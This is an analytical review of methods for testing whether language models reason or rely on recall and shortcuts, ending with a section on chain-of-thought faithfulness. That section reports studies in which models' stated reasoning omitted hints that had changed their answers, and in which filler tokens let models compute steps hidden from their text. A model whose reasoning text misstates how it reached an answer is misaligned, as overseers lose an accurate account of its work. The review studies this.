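Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to start with a theory of what they are measuring. A nomological network is the web of expected connections that Cronbach and Meehl used to decide whether a test measured anxiety or ambition. For reasoning, Freiesleben would borrow the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number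 sequence or judging a syllogism. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. They would combine the results into a score for reasoning and check whether scores across many models show the expected pattern. If models were excellent at reasoning but poor at working memory, either the benchmarks or the network would have to change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature.

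The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now, since studies of models' internals have mainly explained narrow abilities such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben finds this view more practical but objects that it is little help in defining reasoning.

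One objection to borrowing a human network is that it assumes part of what we want to find out. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need revising for models, but argues that starting from the human one keeps "reasoning" close to what users take it to mean. Revising the network would change what "reasoning" means, so two researchers with different networks could both validate their tests and still measure different things.

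Model size can also confound correlations between test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that larger models do better on most benchmarks, so when researchers use psychologists' methods to extract underlying abilities from the scores, the main "ability" is often just a stand-in for the number of parameters. Scores for reasoning and working memory might then rise together across models largely because both increase with model size, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children because both increase with age.

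Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a method based on size and performance trends alone. This makes the scores more informative about how AI models differ. This approach would not satisfy Dr Decode, because two AI models could have the same capability scores and get their answers in different ways.

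### When a failure is misleading

Developmental psychologists have long worried about tests that underestimate children. A three-year-old may know where a doll will look for a toy but not understand the question. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied this idea to language models, using the term "task demands" for the extra abilities a test requires. To test a model's grasp of grammar, for example, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is grammatical, or check which one it gives a higher probability. Asking requires the model to understand the question as well as the grammar.

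Hu and Frank found that models did worse on the more demanding versions of several tasks, and that the gap was largest for smaller models with less training. A small model's low score may therefore partly reflect how well it handles the demands of the test itself.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, without checking whether something else caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a successful strategy because people don't use it. For example, some networks do clock arithmetic by placing numbers around a circle. Children don't add this way, but the method is general and solves the problems, so it would be odd to deny that the networks add only because they do it differently.

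Careless appeals to task demands could excuse any failure. Anyone who blames a failure on a task demand should be able to remove that demand and show that the model then succeeds. In the potemkin study, this would mean asking for a paradox with no rule about adjectives, or for a game whose payoffs may repeat.

Testers can also set the human standard too high. Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* explains the term as judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of what people normally do. People also rely heavily on rules of thumb and familiar patterns. The claim that anyone who can define a concept can also use it may overestimate people in this way, and it would be easy to check by testing them.

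### Clever Hans and Morgan's Canon

Animal researchers have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired teacher called Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee found no trickery, and von Osten seems to have believed he had taught Hans to calculate.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans nearly always failed. Pfungst worked out that questioners were unknowingly leaning forward slightly while they waited and raising their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw their heads rise.

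A sum can test a child's arithmetic because children don't normally get the answer from the examiner's head movements. Hans could, and nobody had thought to remove that information, so sums were a bad test of him. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a similar problem with a test of common sense for machines. In one example, a tree has fallen through a roof, and the machine must work out whether "it" means the tree or the roof when somebody needs to get it removed or repaired. People use what they know about trees and roofs to decide, but a language model could rely on repaired roofs appearing much more often than repaired trees in its training text.

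Writers often cite Pfungst's work alongside Morgan's Canon, a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it learn this by accident, after putting its head through the railings many times, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches.

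Morgan's rule is hard to apply to language models because it isn't clear which explanation is the "lower" one. Levesque's table of sums would be too big to exist, even though storing answers may sound more primitive than calculating them. Morgan later added that the rule doesn't forbid the higher explanation when there is independent evidence for it.

The rule can lead researchers to deny abilities that exist if they use it without that qualification. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial". Gilestro, a neurobiologist who works on insects, describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a reward. The observers then rolled a closer ball, which simple copying doesn't explain. According to Gilestro, critics have responded to each finding like this by insisting that insects only follow reflexes.

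### The mimicry trap

Gilestro thinks some sceptics about language models argue in the same way. They are already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing can't have a certain ability. When it behaves in a way that would be evidence of the ability in anyone else, they call the behaviour imitation. They are in the mimicry trap if they would do this however it behaved.

For example, in the 1770s, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Phillis Wheatley, a young enslaved woman, because printers did not believe that an African woman could have written her poems. The examiners confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley, but "it could not produce a poet". Probably no poem would have changed his mind. Gilestro says the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the argument, not the wrongs done to enslaved people.

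Gilestro would check whether someone is in the trap by asking what a system would have to do to change their mind. The answer must describe a test that someone could run, and the same result must also count as evidence when a person or an animal produces it. The sceptic has to commit to the answer before seeing the results.

Block could answer, because he would look for general procedures inside the machine. Searle would find it harder, since nobody knows how to look for the causal powers he had in mind. Mancoridis and colleagues do well on the first requirement because they specify exactly which failures they are looking for, but they haven't shown that people would pass their tests.

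Gilestro also criticises a 2025 study in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with experts 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance. The researchers still called the models' success an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. This looks like a double standard, although a model that had read a lot about which newspapers are unreliable could match the experts without evaluating any evidence. We can't tell from the poor human scores whether that happened.

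### Evidence from systems that have learned from us

In 2023 the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews gave a more specific reason to discount some of what language models do, which they called the gaming problem. It concerns tests for sentience, the capacity to have feelings. If an injured animal tends its wound, that is some evidence of pain, partly because the animal hasn't learned to do so from written descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about feelings, so it could produce the usual signs whether or not it felt anything.

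Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related argument by comparing models to mimics in nature. Many hoverflies have the stripes of a wasp but no sting. Once we know that an insect has its stripes because they resemble a wasp's, we can't infer a sting from the stripes alone. Similarly, developers train language models to produce text that resembles ours, so the resemblance doesn't by itself show that the mental features behind our text are also behind theirs. Schwitzgebel concludes only that we need other evidence, since a mimic may still have the feature in question. His argument is about consciousness, but it can also be applied to understanding.

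Gilestro replies that people learn from other people's writing too, and that nobody dismisses a mathematician for having studied mathematics. This is a good reply to anyone who discounts everything a model does, but it is weaker against Birch, Andrews and Schwitzgebel, because training on human text affects some kinds of evidence much more than others.

Behaviour supports a claim more strongly the more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a model would say "I see why that works" 95 per cent of the time when it understood an argument, and 90 per cent of the time when it didn't, because people write such things so often, then the remark is almost no evidence of understanding. A correct proof of something nobody had proved before is much stronger evidence, because a system that could only reproduce the style of mathematical writing would be very unlikely to produce one.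 Answers to a well-known exam fall in between, depending on how much of the exam was in the training text.

Gilestro imagines finding one of today's language models in an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internals but no record of how it was made, and suspects that many people would then think it more intelligent. They would have some reason to, since they wouldn't know it had learned from human writing. If they later found out, they should revise what they had inferred from its charming conversation much more than what they had inferred from its proofs.

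## Which behavioural experiments separate reasoning from recall and shortcuts?

A model that answers a question correctly may have recalled the answer from its training text, used a shortcut, or followed a general procedure that would also solve other questions of that kind. To tell these apart, a tester needs a task on which the three would produce different results. A model may well use all three, sometimes within a single answer, so an experiment usually shows only how much of the model's performance each one explains.

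### Altered problems

Changing the numbers in a familiar problem leaves a model with no stored answer to recall. A shortcut may still work, depending on which surface feature it uses. A general procedure should work as well as before if the new version is no harder.

Counterfactual tasks change a rule that people normally take for granted. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sums in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 14 + 35 makes 50, not 49. GPT-4 was nearly always right in base 10 but much less often in base 9. Millière and Buckner mention models that could solve advanced mathematics problems but failed variations on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the feathers are changed to two kilograms and the model still answers that the metal and feathers weigh the same, it has probably recalled the answer to the usual version.

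In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, so that they could vary the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, though the strongest hardly did. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five from the total. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

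Models that still solve most problems when the numbers are changed are not recalling whole answers. Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a shortcut, because in school problems every number usually matters. Children take the same shortcut. When French researchers told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was, many answered with the total number of animals. This didn't show that the pupils couldn't add. Likewise, the kiwi problem shows that a model chose the wrong calculation, but the model may still have a sound method for doing that calculation.

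### Consistency across repeats and variants

All of those models are now obsolete. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent ones on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of its 136 question families has an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the logic and difficulty. The researchers ran every question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on this stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent.

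The pattern of failures is more informative than the number of failures. A model with no procedure for a task should tend to fail every variant of it. If it has a procedure but makes random mistakes, it should fail different questions on different runs. If it relies on a shortcut, it should keep failing the variant where the shortcut doesn't work.

Kelly and colleagues found little sign that models lacked the procedures the questions required. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, and in most families with any failures, only one question was failed. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some runs. Different models also failed the same questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were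 only 11 failures in 324 runs on the other three questions, so nearly all the models had the ability being tested and something about that variant caused them to fail.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph has not necessarily reasoned badly about them. On the mathematical and symbolic families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent even on the strict measure. The clearest sign of recall appeared in only 8 per cent of wrong answers, where a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. People sometimes do this too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

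Varying the time a model spends on a question provides further evidence of whether it is reasoning or recalling. When the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was reduced from high to low, its strict score on the mathematical families fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its score on the visual ones fell by only three points. If the model had simply been recalling the mathematical answers, reducing its effort shouldn't have lowered its score so much.

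The study has no human score to compare with the 85.8 per cent, because the people in it answered only the original questions, once each. They got 90.8 per cent right. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it, so the scores overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general.

### Rising difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The same simple method works for any number of disks. A model that recalls solutions should solve the small puzzles that people usually write out but fail at larger ones, while a model that follows the method should solve the larger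 ones too, apart from slips.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and, with enough disks, fell close to zero. Near that point, the models also started writing less before they answered, although they were well below their output limit. Stating the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

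In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web. That would fit the model recalling solutions, or at least using a procedure it had learned from examples of one puzzle and couldn't apply to the other.

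*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the language model Claude Opus, objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures on those puzzles as errors. They later dropped the impossible puzzles and pointed out that the models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

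Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions exceed a model's maximum answer length. But by Lawsen's own estimate, the limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, and the models failed well below that. Lawsen suggested that the models were ending their answers early, and one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This can't be the whole explanation, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about the 40th of 255, when the models still had ample room.

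Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, and the model still struggled at about eight disks. But when they used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, it got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had much more difficulty getting four or five pairs across in a boat for three. A boat for four lets one pair ferry the others over, a pair at a time, so the solution is a short routine repeated many times, whereas a boat for three requires the solver to search. Gemini could evidently repeat a routine for far longer than any solution it was likely to have read, and the number of moves is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

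### Whether a collapse shows a failure of reasoning

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the Apple design to nine puzzles and made its assumption explicit. They hold that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. Their own formula casts doubt on this. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* moves right with probability *p*ᴸ. At 99.9 per cent per move, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks 88 per cent of the time, with ten disks 36 per cent, and with 12 disks less than 2 per cent. Plotted against the number of disks, this would look like a collapse, even though the model's method and its accuracy per move stayed the same.

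A constant rate of slips doesn't fit the Apple results either. If the first mistake in the eight-disk puzzle comes at around move 40, the model errs on roughly one move in 40. At that rate it would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them, so each move must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. To produce each token, a language model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, using a mechanism called attention. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that this mechanism is always slightly off, that the small errors add up over a long task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy, *a*, on a task of length *c*:

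*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *r* is the rate of noise, *q* is roughly the number of ways the output can go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* at 0.0001, a model's accuracy would fall rapidly from 98 per cent on a task of 50 steps to 63 per cent at 100 steps and 22 per cent at 200.

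Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks at random so that memorised solutions would be useless, and told the models exactly how to work out each move. Accuracy still fell, following the predicted curve. They concluded that small errors had built up, and that the models had not failed at reasoning because the prompts had told them what to do. Shojaee and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly the same result, because they think a model that can't carry out a method it has been given is bad at following logical steps.

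This disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. The faulty steps were not reasoning by Lawrence and Maasch's strict definition, but on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, such errors wouldn't be evidence against reasoning in the models.

The formula has two adjustable numbers, so it could fit many declining curves, and a variant in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. It failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's mistakes didn't follow the curve until the researchers made it work through the digits by a fixed procedure. They suspect it had been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it wasn't using a single general procedure to add, although it could follow one when told to.

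Models make far fewer of these mistakes when they can run code. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the standard program is in many textbooks and a model could recall it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gives better evidence. On deep problems about circuits, frontier models got 1 per cent right without tools and 88 per cent when they could run code. Shojaee and colleagues compare such tools to software that does a student's integration in an exam. The comparison is fair when testing whether a model can carry out long calculations alone, but less fair when testing whether it knows which calculation to do, since the model had to write the code.

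Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem the Apple researchers found, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Utsho and colleagues still found steep declines in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, but both are older than GPT-5.5. Different models also did best on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro got furthest on logic problems, while only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most scrambled Rubik's Cube. This suggests that the models had mostly learned skills for particular puzzles rather than a general way of searching for solutions.

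Long tasks remain hard for newer models. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), an agent has to make discoveries over many stages, such as working out which coins are counterfeit in successive batches from several mints. On three series of 13 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most two of eight instances in each, although a reference solver succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. These tasks depend on memory and planning as well as inference, so a failure could come from any of the three.

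### Stating the rule

Asking a model for the rule behind its answer may reveal that it found the right answer by a shortcut. In 2025, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tried this with puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the rule is to keep only the tallest shape. If the computer stores colours as numbers, and the tallest shape in every example also happens to have the highest number, a model could get the right answer by keeping the shape with the highest number.

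Given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but the rules they stated relied on surface features considerably more often than people's did. Given the grids as pictures, the models were much less accurate, yet many of the rules they stated were the intended ones. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore have overestimated their ability to find the intended rules in text and underestimated it in pictures.

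A shortcut that fits every example is not strictly wrong, because many rules fit any finite set of examples, just as both addition and "quus" fit a set of small sums. The puzzle makers count on solvers to find the same rule natural, but the study shows that models often give a different one. To show that this is a weakness and not just a difference, a tester would need another grid on which the two rules give different answers, and a reason why the intended rule is better. The rule in a model's explanation may also differ from the one that produced its answer.

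Games without instructions avoid some of these difficulties, because a player with the wrong rule soon gets stuck. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from the first half of 2026 played such games. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early. It treated one game as some kind of timer and spent the opening clicking around on that assumption. GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory at all. It noticed that another game involved a mirror, but then considered whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. Comparing a new game with familiar ones is a sensible way to begin, and people do it too, but the models failed to use what happened next to choose between their ideas.

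### Transfer to a related task

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those orbits by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and his colleagues used this history to test what a network had learned. They trained a small network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately.

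The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law, this should have been easy, because it would already have been working out the forces in some form. If it had learned only regularities in the orbits, it would have had to start more or less from scratch. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers looked for an equation that summarised them, they got a formula that bore no resemblance to Newton's, and a different one for each group of solar systems.

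The experiment shows that excellent predictions don't require the deeper law. It doesn't show that the network had merely memorised orbits, because the network predicted new ones. Kepler's methods are also general, within their limits, and the network's first task didn't require it to calculate forces. The result fits Freeborn's idea that networks understand things in pieces that each work within a certain range. But the experiment tested only one small network, trained on nothing but orbits. Large language models have Newton's law many times over in their training data, so a tester faces the reverse problem, that a model may be able to recite the law and still not use it.

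### Patterns of error

Wrong answers can reveal more than right ones about how a system reached them, because different methods tend to fail on different problems. For example, people tend to accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they already believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect.

Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found the same effects in language models. The models did better when the logical answer was also believable, and worse when the two conflicted. They were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to solve. So content effects alone can't show that models don't reason, unless people don't reason either. But they are only weak evidence that models reason as people do, because models could have learned the bias from human writing.

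In other respects, people and models seem to make quite different errors. Kelly and colleagues tested people on a larger pool of questions before choosing the final set from it. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects and read text in pictures, which the models did poorly on. Across 19 types of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. The comparison is rough because people and models did not answer exactly the same questions.

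Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared people and models at a game in which recall doesn't help, because the results are random and there is no answer to remember. Each press of one of four buttons shows red or green. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others 50 per cent. After two to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the odd one out.

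An obvious shortcut is to choose the button that has shown red most often. If button A has shown four reds and two greens, and button B has shown two reds and no greens, this shortcut leads to A. By Bayes' rule, each red multiplies the odds that a button is the special one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The combined multiplier is 1.8⁴ × 0.2² ≈ 0.42 for A and 1.8² = 3.24 for B, so B is the much better choice.

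Perfect play would win 67.8 per cent of these games. People won about 61 per cent, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. To separate skill at drawing conclusions from skill at gathering evidence, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence each player gathered. Several reasoning models drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people did, or better. But every model was worse than people at deciding which button to press next, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Letting the models reason for longer cut their losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut their losses from poor choices of evidence by only 3.0.

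These results make recall an unlikely explanation and count against the crudest shortcuts. They don't establish that the models apply Bayes' rule, because many rules of thumb would give the same answers in most games. They suggest that "reasoning under uncertainty" covers at least two abilities. If so, tests that give the model all the evidence won't measure the one people are still better at.

### Unsolved problems

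The surest way to exclude a recalled answer is to ask a question that nobody has answered. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when you place *n* points on a flat surface. With four points the most is five pairs, but nobody knew how the number grows as *n* gets large. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this unit distance problem in a single attempt in May 2026. Nobody had solved it before, so the solution can't have been in the model's training text.

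A simple shortcut is almost as unlikely, because one wrong essential step makes a proof wrong. The proof is also clearer evidence than some other recent results. Alpöge was working with Claude when he found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is harder to tell how much of the thinking was the model's. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao rediscovered or improved solutions to 67 problems with a system that generates many candidate programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best. Such a system can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Bubeck says OpenAI's model had no such help, not even from a proof-checking program.

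The proof doesn't show how the model found it. The model could have recalled known methods and arguments from different parts of mathematics and combined them, which is roughly what Kambhampati has in mind. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI didn't publish the original chain of thought, only a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. If a company tries a model on many open problems and announces only the ones it solves, even a proof found "in one shot" shows what the model can do but not how often it can do it.

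"General procedure" also needs a looser meaning here than it had for addition, which has a method that always works. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, so neither people nor models can have a method for finding proofs that works in every case. Mathematicians instead rely on a stock of techniques and a sense of which to try. A model that finds new proofs must have something that serves the same purpose, but this could be anything from fitting together large pieces of other people's arguments to building a new argument out of elementary steps.

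Researchers could narrow this range by training a model on text with a particular technique removed, then setting it problems that seem to need that technique. If the model reinvented the technique, recall of it could not explain the model's success. If it failed but an otherwise identical model that had read about the technique succeeded, the second model's success on these problems would depend on what it had read. The same would be true of most mathematicians, so researchers would still need to compare models with people before using this result to deny that the model reasons.

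## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A reasoning model's chain of thought seems to record how the model got from the question to its answer, which the answer alone can't show. Many researchers treat it as such a record. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 regarded them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

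People often confuse three claims about a model's written reasoning. The first is that writing it makes the answer more accurate. The second is that the answer depends on what the text contains, so a different text would have led to a different answer. The third and strongest is that the text, read as ordinary English, describes the process that produced the answer. This could be false even if the other two are true. A knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk, and untying it might make them forget, but the knot doesn't describe anything. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "reasoning tokens" for the symbols that carry a computation from one step to the next and "reasoning text" for the same symbols as an English reader understands them.

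### Why writing out steps helps

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process every token of their input at once through a fixed number of layers. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A longer question adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. So a single pass can do many computations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

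Suppose someone swaps five cups many times, and the model has to say what order they end up in. Each swap acts on the order the last swap left, so with enough swaps, a single pass through the model can't work out the final order. If the model writes down the order after every swap, each pass only has to work out one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much writing out steps adds to what an idealised transformer can solve. If standard conjectures in computer science are right, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve such problems for inputs of every length, however it is trained. It can if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, which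 covers most practical algorithms. These results concern what some transformer could do, and a trained one may not have learned to do it.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a puzzle equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Models that wrote down each orientation were right every time, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60. Models that had learned to answer without writing the steps lost track after about eight rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

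The researchers also let larger reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, finish their chains of thought on mathematics problems, then erased the text and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, so the answers did depend on the text. This is partly because the text usually states the answer by the end. When one model kept only the first half of its text on a set of competition problems, it got 33 per cent right, and that half already contained the answer in 38 per cent of cases. Shuffling the sentences hardly affected accuracy, probably because the model could still find the sentence containing the answer.

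### Hints that the text leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

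The figures depend a good deal on the method. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. But all these studies found many omissions, and the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes argued for "yes" both when asked whether X was bigger than Y and when asked whether Y was bigger than X.

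A chain of thought that omits a hint may still have helped produce the answer, just as a pupil who glances at a neighbour's answer may still work through the problem to check it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right in general, but in these tests the hint had changed the answer, so a text that gives only other reasons is at best incomplete. Boghossian held that a person's reasons for a conclusion must have played a part in her drawing it. By that standard, the reasons a model states are sometimes only some of its reasons, or not its reasons at all.

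### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, went further and replaced the words with dots. They gave a transformer with only 34 million parameters lists of numbers and asked whether any three added up to zero in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. It failed on longer lists when it had to answer immediately, but could reach 100 per cent accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer. The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can add different pairs at the same time. The model needed special training to use the dots, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them.

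Some large models now answer more accurately when filler such as dots separates the question from the place for the answer, even without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent on short systems of equations, and from 54 to about 72 per cent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They also found intermediate results inside the network at the filler positions. A model can therefore work through several steps that don't appear in its text.

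Filler can't replace written reasoning on every problem. All the dots pass through the same layers, so they let the model do more work in parallel but don't let it build one result on another indefinitely. Filler didn't help on the rotation puzzle, which requires a long chain of dependent steps. The equations were short enough for the model to solve some of them in a single pass. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on the same equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it, so the text followed the computation in that case.

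### Training on the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) from Kambhampati's group tested whether a model's working has to be correct for its answer to be correct. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes. The models first wrote a trace, a list of the squares that a standard search algorithm would examine, and then the path. Unlike English, these traces have a definite meaning, so a program could check every step.

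On mazes without loops, a model trained only on finished paths solved 10 per cent, while one also trained on correct traces solved 80 per cent. The researchers then shuffled the training traces, so that each maze was paired with the trace for a different maze. The model trained on this data solved 83 per cent, though none of the traces it produced was valid for the maze it was given. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the one trained on correct traces. A check with a larger model, Qwen3 8B, gave largely similar results.

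So a trace can help without being true. But a model that learned from correct traces may still use the content of its own. Training on irrelevant traces would teach a model not to rely on their content, and that model may have learned to use the extra tokens as the small transformer used dots. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces were wrong, which suggests that a model trained on mostly correct traces uses their content.

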